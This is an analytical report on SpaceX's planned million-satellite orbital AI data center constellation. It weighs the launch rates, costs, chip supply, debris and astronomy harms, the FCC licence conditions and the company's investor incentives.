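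Space in useful orbits is also limited. Nishball and colleagues cite estimates that low Earth orbit, up to 2,000 km, could hold between about 100,000 and more than a million satellites, depending on how far apart they must stay and how much collision risk is accepted. If the low estimate is right, 100,000 AI1s would leave no room for Starlink or anyone else. They would supply 12 GW at SpaceX's published average of 120 kW each, or 16 GW at the larger version's 160 kW.

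Dawn-dusk orbits are a small part of that space. They all follow the day-night line, so they can vary in altitude but hardly at all in direction. One such orbit at an altitude of about 750 km is roughly 45,000 km around. If satellites were 100 km apart, one would pass a given point about every 13 seconds, and about 450 would fit on the ring. A million would need more than 2,200 rings. If the rings all lay in the same plane between 500 and 1,000 km up, they would be only about 220 m apart, three times the wingspan of an AI1.

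SpaceX could fit in more satellites by spacing them more closely and relying on their steering, or by tilting some of the orbits away from the day-night line. Satellites in tilted orbits spend more time in shadow and need to be heavier, so crowding would eventually raise the cost of each kilowatt. Putting satellites much farther out, at the point between the Earth and the Sun where they could stay in constant sunlight, would solve the crowding, but a signal would take about ten seconds to get there and back.

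Debris rules could limit the number of satellites before orbits run out of room. The FCC's licence includes a condition on debris, and a serious collision could lead regulators to tighten the rules for every operator. Debris in a crowded orbit threatens every satellite that crosses it, whereas a power shortage in Virginia doesn't stop anyone from building in Texas.

### Costs that fall on other people

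Part of the appeal of orbit is that nobody lives nearby. Novelly (2026) writes in *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it* that Americans don't want data centers near them, but that moving them to space causes new problems. The cost models don't count any of these problems as a cost to SpaceX.

**Debris.** Two satellites that collide can break into thousands of pieces, each of which can hit something else. Michelman (2026) reports in *Government Approves SpaceX's Plan to Launch One Million Satellites* that experts expect a higher risk of an "orbital traffic jam". If only 1% of a million satellites failed and could no longer steer, there would be 10,000 dead ones, roughly as many as Starlink has working today. Near the bottom of the licensed range, thin air drags debris down within years or decades, but at 1,000 km debris can stay up for centuries.

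The satellites' large panels and radiators would brighten the night sky by reflecting sunlight. *Orbital data centers could outshine the Milky Way* (Frommer, 2026) reports that this could disrupt astronomy and fragile ecosystems unless operators take drastic steps. One expert says in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026) that the satellites "would be visible from everybody's backyard". The orbit that suits solar power makes the problem worse in the evening and before dawn, because satellites above the day-night line are in full sunlight while the ground below is in twilight.

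**Launch and reentry pollution.** Launching a data center into orbit would release much less carbon dioxide than powering one on the ground with gas. A Starship carrying 150 tons burns about 30 kg of propellant for each kilogram it delivers, and roughly a fifth of that propellant is methane. Launching the 18 kg of satellite needed for one kilowatt would release around 320 kg of carbon dioxide. Generating a kilowatt from an efficient gas plant for five years would release about 17,500 kg, more than 50 times as much. But ground solar would also avoid most of the gas plant's emissions, and the comparison leaves out manufacturing and the effects of releasing soot and water vapor high in the atmosphere.

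Reentry causes a different kind of pollution. Ars Technica's *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026) calculates that SpaceX would retire about 200,000 satellites a year if each lasts five years. Based on a filing from May, about 40,000 of those would burn up in the atmosphere each year, or about 110 a day. At 2.1 tons each, they would total 84,000 tons a year. Their aluminum would damage the ozone layer for decades, though nobody knows yet by how much.

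SpaceX might push some or all of the other 160,000 satellites into a distant disposal orbit. This would keep their metal out of the atmosphere but leave up to 336,000 tons of used hardware in space every year. Recyclers can, at least in principle, recover copper, gold and other metals from old servers on the ground. Ars Technica points out that these materials are lost for good whether a satellite burns up in the atmosphere or goes to a disposal orbit.

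Supporters reply that ground data centers harm people too. Satellites would spare communities the noise and other local effects, an argument CBS News also reports, and they use no local water. Forethought agrees that orbital data centers cause fewer ongoing environmental harms than sites powered by the grid or gas. This is a fair point about a town next to a row of turbines, but that town can at least fight the project at a local hearing. People who object to the satellites can appeal only to a national regulator, and the FCC has already rejected the American Astronomical Society's objections. *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space* (Brogan, 2026) reports that astronomical organizations responded to the approval with alarm.

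SpaceX says on its Starmind page that it is "prioritizing safety and long-term orbital sustainability" and will protect the space environment for future generations. The page gives no limits for brightness, collision risk or the metal released on reentry.

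## How many launches, satellites and chips would it take to matter?

SpaceX wants to add 100 GW of computing in orbit every year. SpaceWar reports that goal from the company's Form S-1, the filing for its share sale, with deployment beginning in 2028. The date probably refers to the first satellites, since the world isn't yet building 100 GW a year even on the ground. According to Canales, SpaceX says the goal will take thousands of launches a year. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that US authorities have approved or cleared so far.

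Orbital computing could matter at a much lower rate. Forethought suggests that 10% of new data center capacity would be a meaningful share. It cites forecasts of perhaps 100 GW of new ground-based data centers by 2030, or about 25 GW a year if construction is spread over four years. The highest estimate from Nishball and colleagues works out to about 62 GW a year outside China. At these rates, SpaceX would have to add roughly 3 to 7 GW a year in orbit to make up 10% of all new capacity.

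### From gigawatts to launches

At SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton, a 100-ton payload of AI1 satellites would carry 7 MW of computing. Adding 100 GW a year would take about 14,300 launches, or 39 a day. Doubling the payload to 200 tons, which SpaceX expects from a later version of Starship, would halve the number of launches.

The result also depends on the satellite's mass:

| Satellite | Payload | Computing per launch | Launches for 100 GW | Computing from 145 launches |
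|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI1, 70 kW per ton | 100 tons | 7 MW | 14,300 | 1.0 GW |
| AI1, 70 kW per ton | 200 tons | 14 MW | 7,100 | 2.0 GW |
| AI1, 18 kg per average kW | 100 tons | 5.6 MW | 18,000 | 0.8 GW |
| SpaceX's later target, 100 kW per ton | 200 tons | 20 MW | 5,000 | 2.9 GW |
| Forethought's conservative design, about 44 kg per kW | 150 tons | 3.4 MW | 29,000 | 0.5 GW |

With the 100-ton Starship payload in SpaceX's filing, the company's goal would take well over ten thousand launches. "Thousands of launches" is a fair description only if Starship carries about 200 tons.

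A 10% share, or 3 to 7 GW a year, would be far easier to reach. At 7 MW per launch, it would still take about 430 to 1,000 launches a year, three to seven times the number approved. Even the approved launches could be significant for SpaceX's own AI business, since one or two gigawatts a year would be a large addition to the 2 GW it expects to have on the ground by the end of 2026.

### Replacing a million satellites

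If each satellite lasts five years, a constellation of one million needs 200,000 replacements a year to stay the same size. The original AI1 design weighs about 2.1 tons, so 47 would fit within a 100-ton payload. The larger version would weigh about 3.6 tons if SpaceX keeps to 70 kW per ton, so 27 would fit. At 30 to 50 satellites per flight, the replacements would take 4,000 to 6,700 launches a year, or 11 to 18 a day.

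The 145 approved launches could carry roughly 4,400 to 7,300 satellites a year. If each satellite lasted five years, that rate could maintain a fleet of about 22,000 to 36,000, or 2% to 4% of a million. That would still be at least twice as many satellites as Starlink has today.

The goal of adding 100 GW a year is also too big for the million-satellite licence. With five-year lives, the satellites in orbit would eventually total 500 GW, so each of a million would have to average 500 kW. The larger AI1 averages about 160 kW, so SpaceX would need either satellites about three times as powerful or permission for about three million of them. A million satellites at 160 kW each would need 200,000 replacements a year, which come to 32 GW, about a third of the goal.

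### How often SpaceX flies now

SpaceX launched 61 orbital missions in 2022, 98 in 2023, 139 in 2024 and 165 in 2025, according to Tunguz. Almost all of them were Falcon 9 flights. No other company launches nearly as many, but SpaceX's annual growth has slowed from 61% to 42% to 19%. The company had completed 620 orbital launches in total when it filed for its share sale. The 100 GW goal would require 23 times that many every year at 100 tons per flight.

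Starship's task is easier than the number of launches suggests, because each flight can carry much more than a Falcon 9. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX says it has launched about 7,400 tons since 2023, more than 80% of all the mass that reached orbit worldwide. Seventy-four Starships carrying 100 tons each could have carried that mass. But if all 7,400 tons had been AI1 satellites, they would supply only about half a gigawatt.

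Starship has flown four times in 2026, and a fifth flight is due in mid-December. If flights then doubled every year, SpaceX would pass 145 a year in 2031, reach the 10% range in 2033 and pass 14,000 in 2038. Falcon's flight count grew more slowly than that in each of the last three years, and SpaceX would have to keep doubling Starship flights for more than a decade to pass 14,000.

Reliability would also have to improve. Fortune puts the Falcon rockets' success rate at more than 99%, which is excellent for a rocket, but 14,300 launches a year at exactly 99% would mean 143 failures, or one every two and a half days. Even a 99.9% rate would mean about one a month. Investigators often ground a rocket after a failure, and SpaceX has no other rocket that could take over Starship's work.

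### Would regulators allow more launches?

Forethought also gives 145, which it describes as the limit in current site approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US rocket launches. The limit covers all Starship flights, so Starmind satellites would have to share those flights with Starlink and paying customers.

The cap is unlikely to hold SpaceX back for the next few years, given how rarely Starship flies now. Forethought thinks regulators will more likely than not raise it in time. Two executive orders, from August and December 2025, direct agencies to speed up or eliminate environmental reviews for launch licences, and the current administration favors commercial space companies.

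Raising the limit to several hundred launches seems plausible on that basis. But at 100 tons per flight, the 100 GW goal would require raising it a hundredfold. Forethought warns that this could provoke new political opposition and that a later administration may be less sympathetic. People who live near a launch site might accept a launch every few days but object to a dozen or more a day.

### Forethought's slow and fast scenarios

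Forethought describes a conservative and a bullish scenario for how orbital computing could grow. It says these estimates are especially uncertain because there are few good precedents.

| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Starship becomes rapidly reusable | mid-2030 | 2027 |
| Rocket factories | 3 | 4 |
| Starships built | 18 by 2031 | at least 48 by early 2028 |
| Time between flights | 6 days | 1 day |
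| Launches | about 1,095 during 2031 | more than 10,000 in a year |
| Computing in orbit | about 4 GW from the 2031 launches | up to 100 GW by the end of 2030 |

Orbital computing could easily grow more slowly than in the slow scenario. The scenario's 1,095 launches are what 18 Starships could make if each flew every six days for a whole year (18 × 365 ÷ 6), with no time lost to crashes, bad weather or long repairs. Each rocket would make about 61 flights that year, while SpaceX's most-used Falcon booster had made 35 in total by June 2026. The 1,095 launches are also more than seven times the current FAA limit.

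Forethought may understate the significance of 4 GW. It calls the amount negligible next to 100 GW of construction on the ground by 2030, but that compares one year of launches with several years of building. If ground sites added 25 GW a year, 4 GW in orbit would be about 14% of all capacity added that year. If they added 62 GW a year, it would be about 6%.

One condition of the fast scenario has been met so far, as Starship began deploying Starlink V3 satellites in 2026. The next is rapid reuse in 2027, but SpaceX has not yet reflown a ship. The scenario also needs lighter satellites or many more flights than the minimum, because getting 100 GW from 10,000 launches takes 10 MW per launch, nearly three times as much as in the slow scenario.

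For the next few years, something at or below the slow scenario looks much more likely than the fast one.

### Factories for rockets and satellites

SpaceX is building two Starship factories, called Gigabays, in Texas and Florida. Forethought reports that both were due to be finished by the end of 2026 and that SpaceX has discussed eventually making about 365 Starships a year. Boeing makes 737s a little faster than that, at about 40 a month. At 365 a year, each Starship would have to fly 39 times to provide 14,300 launches. If each lasted only ten flights, SpaceX would need more than 1,400 new ones every year.

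SpaceX's plan to make "thousands" of AI satellites at its Gigasat factory from late 2027 fits the currently approved launches fairly well. Reaching 1 GW would take 6,250 satellites averaging 160 kW each, which is within the range that 145 flights could carry.

The factory's initial output and the launches both fall far short of a million satellites. Making 200,000 satellites a year means finishing about 550 a day. Starlink is the best precedent, and Forethought says SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025. Starmind would need 80 times as many a year, and each would be larger and contain a full rack of AI chips. At 250 kW of panels per satellite, Starmind would also need 50 GW of solar panels a year. Epoch AI expects the whole US to add about 40 GW of solar power a year through 2030.

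Forethought doesn't expect satellite production to be a major bottleneck, because companies have several years to prepare before launches become cheap and frequent. That is reasonable for the first few gigawatts, because SpaceX already makes satellites in volume and can adapt Starlink's clean rooms, test equipment and automated assembly. But Forethought acknowledges that nobody mass-produces data center hardware for space today, and that packing so many hot chips into a satellite creates new problems.

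### Chips may run short before rockets do

Chips could become a tighter limit than launch capacity by the time Starship flies often, according to Forethought. If each satellite carries 72 graphics processors, launching 100 GW a year would take 45 million processors if satellites average 160 kW, or 60 million if they average 120 kW. Nishball and colleagues expect the world outside China to add at most about 62 GW of AI chips a year, because chip factories limit supply. On that forecast, SpaceX couldn't reach 100 GW a year even if it bought all of those chips.

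At the $21 billion to $25.6 billion per gigawatt that Deutsche Bank and Forethought assume, the chips for 100 GW would cost $2.1 trillion to $2.6 trillion every year. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* gives SpaceX's 2025 revenue as $18.7 billion, which is less than the chips for one gigawatt would cost. Even for the amount of computing that 145 Starships could carry, the chips would cost more than the launches at nearly any Starship cost that analysts consider.

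In the long term, SpaceX plans to get its chips from its Terafab factory, whose planned output of a terawatt a year is ten times the 100 GW goal. But the factory's D3 chip requires closing a gap of five to six generations in manufacturing technology, according to SpaceWar. Leading chipmakers usually take two or three years per generation, so closing it would take more than a decade at the industry's normal pace.

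Terafab wouldn't have to repeat every step, because it could buy modern equipment and perhaps license a process from an established manufacturer. It would still have to learn to make advanced chips with few defects, which is difficult even for companies with decades of experience. SpaceX is relying on Nvidia chips for the first satellites, and it will have to compete with ground data centers to buy them.

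### Why flying often makes each flight cheaper

The launch costs that would make Starmind competitive depend on Starship flying often. SpaceX has to pay for launch pads, factories and thousands of engineers whether it launches or not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these fixed costs come to $2 billion a year and each flight carries 100 tons:

| Flights a year | Fixed cost per flight | Fixed cost per kg |
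|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 million | $2,000 |
| 145 | $14 million | $138 |
| 1,000 | $2 million | $20 |

Forethought's formula has no separate term for these expenses, so its estimate of $93 per kilogram for early full reuse applies only at a high flight rate. At ten flights a year, the cost could be many times higher, even if every rocket came back in perfect condition.

Reuse saves money only when there is enough demand for launches. A Starship that can fly 25 times but flies twice a year would take more than 12 years to spread its build cost over all 25 flights. SpaceX would probably have replaced the design long before then.

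Reuse also reduces the number of new rockets SpaceX needs. If each rocket flies 25 times, 145 launches a year use up fewer than six rockets. Two factories designed for hundreds would sit almost idle, and each rocket would have to cover a larger share of their cost. The $90 million build cost that Forethought assumes for every scenario might then be too low. SpaceX would need thousands of launches a year to get the full benefit of both mass production and reuse.

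Starmind is meant to break this circle by giving Starship a customer large enough to keep it busy. The risk is that SpaceX must buy many satellites and chips while launches are still expensive, before it knows how far the cost will fall.

Launches could become cheap at far fewer than 14,000 flights a year. Google's researchers estimated that about 180 Starship launches a year would bring the price down to $200 per kilogram by around 2035, and that is slightly more than the 145 now approved. SpaceX could plausibly make launches cheap enough for a small orbital fleet to compete while still launching far too rarely to deploy a million satellites.

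### What the November licence requires

The FCC's licence for Starmind, order DA 26-1273 of November 25, sets four deadlines. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that satellites count toward these deadlines only once they are operating in their assigned orbits. The launch rates in the table assume 30 to 50 satellites per flight. The rate for the second deadline also assumes that deployment begins in late 2027.

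| Deadline | Satellites operating | Satellites added per year | Launches per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | – | – |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 12,500 | 250–420 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 | 2,700–4,400 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 5,000–8,300 |

These rates leave out replacements, which would add thousands of launches a year by the end. The first deadline is very easy to meet, but the second already requires about two to three times as many launches as US authorities have approved.

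If SpaceX misses a deadline, it could lose permission to launch the remaining satellites, but it would lose little money. The FCC normally makes satellite companies post a bond, which they forfeit if they don't build what they promised. Canales reports that the FCC required no bond for Starmind. Asking for a million satellites therefore cost SpaceX little more than asking for ten thousand, so the licence is weak evidence that SpaceX intends to build the entire constellation.

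The approval is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC deferred part of its decision on what happens to old satellites. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two altitude bands below 600 km. SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and get the licence modified before it can use the other four bands, which start at 686 km or higher.

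The FCC normally requires satellites at these heights to reenter the atmosphere within five years of ending their missions. SpaceX wants the option of moving some of the higher ones into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun. According to GeekRadar, it will have to justify this before deploying any satellite it plans to dispose of that way. The first AI1s can probably launch without waiting for a decision, since their planned altitude of about 600 km seems to fall in or near the lower bands, but a million satellites almost certainly could not all fit there.

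CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* adds that the licence lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If SpaceX certified a working satellite in late 2027, the licence would expire in late 2042, two years after the last deadline. If a backup radio transmission causes harmful interference to other operators, SpaceX must also stop it until the problem is fixed.

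The FCC rejected the petitions from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, concluding that the constellation "serves the public interest" and dismissing environmental concerns as outside its authority, according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). It approved the satellites without an environmental review, and environmental groups and astronomers condemned the decision in Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026).

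The FCC also did not have to decide whether Starmind makes commercial sense. GeekRadar notes that permission to use backup radio frequencies gives little indication of how much computing SpaceX could sell or at what price. SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often operators had to act to avoid a close approach.

Two outside commentators doubt that SpaceX will build the full constellation of a million satellites. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, told the Associated Press that it was "a fantasy" and would not happen, partly because shedding heat is difficult. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, but used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed the licence. The launch figures do support the doubt about a million satellites, but they don't rule out a fleet of several thousand in the early 2030s, which would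 need only one or two hundred Starship flights in total.

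## Why might SpaceX build it even if it costs more?

SpaceX owns the rocket, the satellite factory, the Starlink network that would carry the data, and an AI lab that could use the computing, which changes what Starmind costs the company and what it might gain. A company that had to buy its launches, satellites and data links would have little reason to choose AI1 while it costs 9% to 26% more than a ground site.

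### What SpaceX saves by owning everything

SpaceX would save more by avoiding a supplier's margin on launch than on anything else. At Voyager's price of $90 million for a launch, a customer with a 100-ton payload would pay $900 per kilogram. With early full reuse, SpaceX's own cost would be about $140 per kilogram, based on Forethought's figures.

Musk says SpaceX launches competitors' satellites at the same price it charges other customers, according to *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), an account of the August call with analysts. But a competitor would still pay more than six times what a Starmind flight costs SpaceX.

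SpaceX doesn't have this advantage yet, because a flight that uses up both stages costs it more than Voyager's price.

Starlink's production lines and relay network also save money. SpaceX's AI lab, which makes the chatbot Grok, could be Starmind's first customer. SpaceX then wouldn't have to promise an outside customer reliable service. It could start with jobs that tolerate errors and move them back to the ground if a satellite failed.

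The computing still costs money when SpaceX is its own customer, though. Grok has to earn money from people outside the company, and once SpaceX launches a rack of chips, it can't rent that rack out on the ground.

### What is a Starship flight worth?

SpaceX's own cost, about $14 million per flight, is the right figure only if the rocket would otherwise sit idle. Otherwise, the cost of launching Starmind also includes the opportunity cost, which is the profit SpaceX gives up by not using the flight for something else.

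The table recalculates the earlier estimate for AI1 in 2029 using different values for a flight. In that estimate, one gigawatt takes 225 flights of 100 tons each, including those carrying extra satellites to make up for failed chips.

| What SpaceX gives up per flight | Value of a flight | Launches for 1 GW | Five-year total, with chips | Compared with ground sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own cost | $14 million | $3 billion | $45 billion | 6–22% more |
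| A paying customer | $90 million | $20 billion | $62 billion | 46–69% more |
| Starlink capacity | $150 million | $34 billion | $76 billion | 78–105% more |

The Starlink value comes from a comparison Musk made on the October analyst call. 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript, quotes him as saying that Flight 14 added as much Starlink bandwidth as ten Falcon 9 launches, with the rocket only about half full. Ten Falcon 9 launches cost SpaceX at least $150 million, based on the industry estimates given earlier. A Starship flight saves that much only if SpaceX would otherwise have launched the Falcons, but SpaceX still launches many of them, including 21 for Starlink in the third quarter.

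Paying customers probably won't fill all of Starship's flights. SpaceX's launch services brought in $1.13 billion in the third quarter, equal to about 13 flights at $90 million each. Some of those missions, such as astronaut flights, will stay on Falcon for now.

Starlink could use far more Starship flights than US authorities have approved so far. Musk expects it to grow to about 100,000 satellites within roughly three years. A Starship can carry up to 60 of the new V3 satellites, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of its share-sale filing. Adding 90,000 satellites would take at least 1,500 flights, or 500 a year, compared with the roughly 145 a year now approved.

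Musk has also become less optimistic about how often Starship will fly. In August he expected at least one flight a day within about a year (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month*). By October he was predicting one a week in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second half, possibly more by the end of the year. If Musk is right about both Starlink's growth and the new schedule, nearly every Starmind flight in 2027 will replace a Starlink flight.

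### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX listed its shares on June 12 at $135 each, which valued the company at just under $1.8 trillion. In the filing, it estimated that the markets it could sell into are worth $28.5 trillion, a little less than the annual output of the US economy. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of that, including $22.7 trillion for business applications and $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure.

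The estimate has no separate line for orbital computing, which would mostly fall under AI infrastructure. That category is about 8% of the total, and ground data centers can also serve it, so the total depends very little on whether Starmind works. The estimate also measures what all companies in those markets could sell, not what SpaceX expects to earn.

For comparison, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, forecast before the listing that SpaceX would have $150 billion in revenue in 2040. That forecast apparently leaves out most of the AI business, since PitchBook's estimate of 2025 revenue is close to what SpaceX earned from launches and Starlink alone.

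SpaceX was more cautious about orbital computing in its IPO filing than Musk has been in public. Musk called it a "no-brainer" at Davos in January and said it was two to three years away, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. In the filing, SpaceX says only that orbital data centers can "eventually" cost less than ground ones. It warns that its orbital plans rely on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", and that it may be impossible to determine when it will reach its goal of 100 GW a year.

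Warnings like these are partly routine. The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explains that US law requires companies to list their risks, which also protects them from lawsuits. But one of the warnings is unusually specific. SpaceX says AI satellites "at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". It published this six weeks before Berger reached essentially the same conclusion in July. SpaceX adds that it could launch early AI satellites without full reuse, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

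The filing also ties some of Musk's pay to computing in space. Musk receives about 302 million shares, worth $41 billion at the listing price, if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and completes data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. (Another billion shares depend on a Mars colony of at least a million people.)

One hundred terawatts is 1,000 times SpaceX's annual goal and about 200 times average US power generation. Reaching it would take more than 600 million AI1 satellites. The target gives Musk a reason to favor very large plans for space, but even a complete Starmind constellation wouldn't come close to earning him the shares. His existing stake gives him a much more immediate interest in the share price.

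### The AI money comes from the ground

SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company in the third quarter of 2026, and none of its revenue came from computing in orbit.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $7.56 billion | $0.43 billion | Renting out ground data centers, the coding tool Cursor, Grok, the social network X |
| Connectivity | $5.25 billion | $2.37 billion | Starlink |
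| Space | $1.77 billion | –$0.01 billion | Launches, less the cost of developing Starship |

SpaceX's AI revenue was $2.56 billion in the second quarter, including $1.6 billion from new cloud contracts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). AI revenue then nearly tripled in three months. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Google and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, among the customers renting computing.

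In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centers. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to about half of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter. Either company can now end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so the income is less secure than a three-year contract suggests.

Anthropic's price works out to about $5.30 per chip-hour. Nishball and colleagues estimated the cost of a chip-hour, after allowing for failures, at $2.49 on the ground and $10.91 in orbit with today's technology. At $5.30, a ground data center would bring in about twice its cost, and an orbital one about half. The chips may not be the same, but the gap is wide enough to show why SpaceX is expanding on the ground first.

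SpaceX can also build quickly on the ground. It got the first part of Colossus running in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91. SpaceX says a new 100 MW site typically takes about two years. Musk said in October that the company would have 2.5 to 3 GW on the ground by the end of 2026 and add 10 GW in 2027. If SpaceX used every Starship flight that US authorities have approved for a year, it could launch only about 0.8 GW of AI1 satellites.

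Musk also said SpaceX would add 20 GW of power and cooling in 2027, about twice what its new chips need, because he sees power and cooling as a tighter limit on AI than chips. If SpaceX manages this, it will have room on the ground for every chip it can get. An AI1 launched in 2027 would then use chips that SpaceX could have run on the ground, so the argument that orbit is the fastest way to add computing would not apply to SpaceX itself, at least for that year.

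SpaceX spent $18.4 billion on capital projects in the second quarter, $15.8 billion of it on AI, according to Fortune (2026), and another $19.6 billion in the third. It expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, which would bring the year's total to between $83 billion and $88 billion. SpaceX doesn't report Starmind as a separate business, so investors can't tell from the segment results how much of this spending goes to it. On the October call, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said only that Starmind satellite launches would begin in 2027.

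### The case for a small fleet

A trial fleet would be cheap relative to SpaceX's spending. Ten Starship flights could carry about 470 of the original AI1 satellites, which together would average 56 MW of computing power. At Deutsche Bank's price for the satellites and Forethought's price for the chips, the hardware would cost about $2.2 billion. Launching it would add $0.1 billion at SpaceX's own cost, or $0.9 billion if the flights displaced paying customers. Even the higher total, $3.1 billion, is less than a tenth of what SpaceX plans to spend in the fourth quarter of 2026.

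The same computing would cost about $2.1 billion on the ground. If the satellites worked, SpaceX would lose only what it spent on them beyond that amount. The experiment would then cost $0.2 billion to $1 billion, though probably more with the first satellites off a new production line.

In return, SpaceX would learn how often chips fail in orbit, whether a lightweight radiator lasts, and how much a satellite costs to build. Nobody can answer these questions well on the ground. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that orbit eventually becomes $2.6 billion per gigawatt cheaper than a grid-connected site, as in Forethought's $100 scenario, and that SpaceX then launches 10 GW. The expected saving would be $2.6 billion, about enough to justify the trial even if the satellites earned nothing. SpaceX could stop after the trial if the results were bad.

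Supporters also argue that Starmind would give Starship enough flights to bring down the cost of each one. This doesn't fit well with the argument for a small fleet, because ten flights are too few to lower the cost much. Starlink, which already makes money, could also fill hundreds of flights a year. Starmind would therefore help Starship's economics mainly once SpaceX could launch more often than Starlink needs.

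### The case that it supports the share price

Critics think the promise of orbital computing is worth more to SpaceX than the computing itself. Altman's accusation in July was one version of this argument. Tokos (2026) made a broader one for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, two weeks after the listing, in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*. Tokos warns that companies like SpaceX may offer the "illusion of a solution" to justify high share prices and weaken competitors. Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, already rely on SpaceX for launches, and AI companies might come to rely on it for computing power in space. Tokos wants US agencies to form a joint task force to examine whether such plans are feasible and how they affect competition.

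The technical part of this criticism is weak because it is based on a single large facility, not a constellation of small satellites. Tokos cites a calculation that one orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square meters) of radiators. That equals the combined radiator area of about 1,800 AI1 satellites, which corresponds to a facility of more than 200 MW.

Tokos also treats SpaceX's value of nearly $3 trillion soon after its listing as a sign that investors believe in orbital data centers. But the share price reflects the whole company, including Starlink and the data centers on the ground, and by early August it had fallen about 50% from its peak.

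The argument about incentives is much stronger. SpaceX's operating profit in the third quarter was $2.8 billion, about a seventh of its capital spending, so it depends on investors and lenders. Gerut reports that analysts expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. SpaceX also agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in its own shares, so a higher share price meant handing over fewer of them. SpaceX therefore benefits when investors get excited about a product, even one that is years away.

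Some evidence suggests that Starmind is more than a story for investors. SpaceX is building a satellite factory and has redesigned a computer with Nvidia, both of which are expensive. Musk's shares are locked up until 2027, so he couldn't have sold them during the early excitement. Investors also have a reason to value the AI business without Starmind, because ground computing is growing.

Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are donors and says donations don't influence its findings. All three compete with SpaceX in computing, though Google also owns SpaceX shares.

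Both explanations could be true, because SpaceX could run a sensible experiment and still oversell it. The hardware and the modest cost of a trial make a small fleet look like a reasonable investment. The share-price explanation better fits the claims about a million satellites, since SpaceX can make those claims long before it has to pay for the satellites.

### What rivals' spending shows

Other companies are working on orbital computing too, which suggests that the idea isn't just a way to sell SpaceX shares. But their interest is weaker evidence that orbital computing will be profitable.

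Google is studying orbital data centers through Project Suncatcher, but its researchers don't expect launches to be cheap enough until around 2035. Google also invested early in SpaceX, rents ground-based computing from it and, according to Tokos, has discussed orbital data centers with it. Google's interest isn't an independent endorsement, because it would benefit if SpaceX succeeded.

The Next Web also lists Blue Origin among the companies with an orbital computing program. Blue Origin has its own rocket to fill, so it has much the same motive as SpaceX. Its involvement shows that orbital computing appeals to companies that own rockets, but gives little evidence about whether anyone else would choose it.

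Starcloud is more informative because it has no rocket and has to pay market prices for launches. It has run an Nvidia chip in orbit and raised $250 million this year, and investors valued it at $2.3 billion in August. That doesn't mean they consider success likely, since about a 5% chance of Starcloud one day being worth $50 billion would be enough to justify the valuation. Even with satellites as cheap as Deutsche Bank expects AI1 to be, $250 million would pay for only about 4 MW of computing at Voyager's launch price, less than a single Starship could carry.
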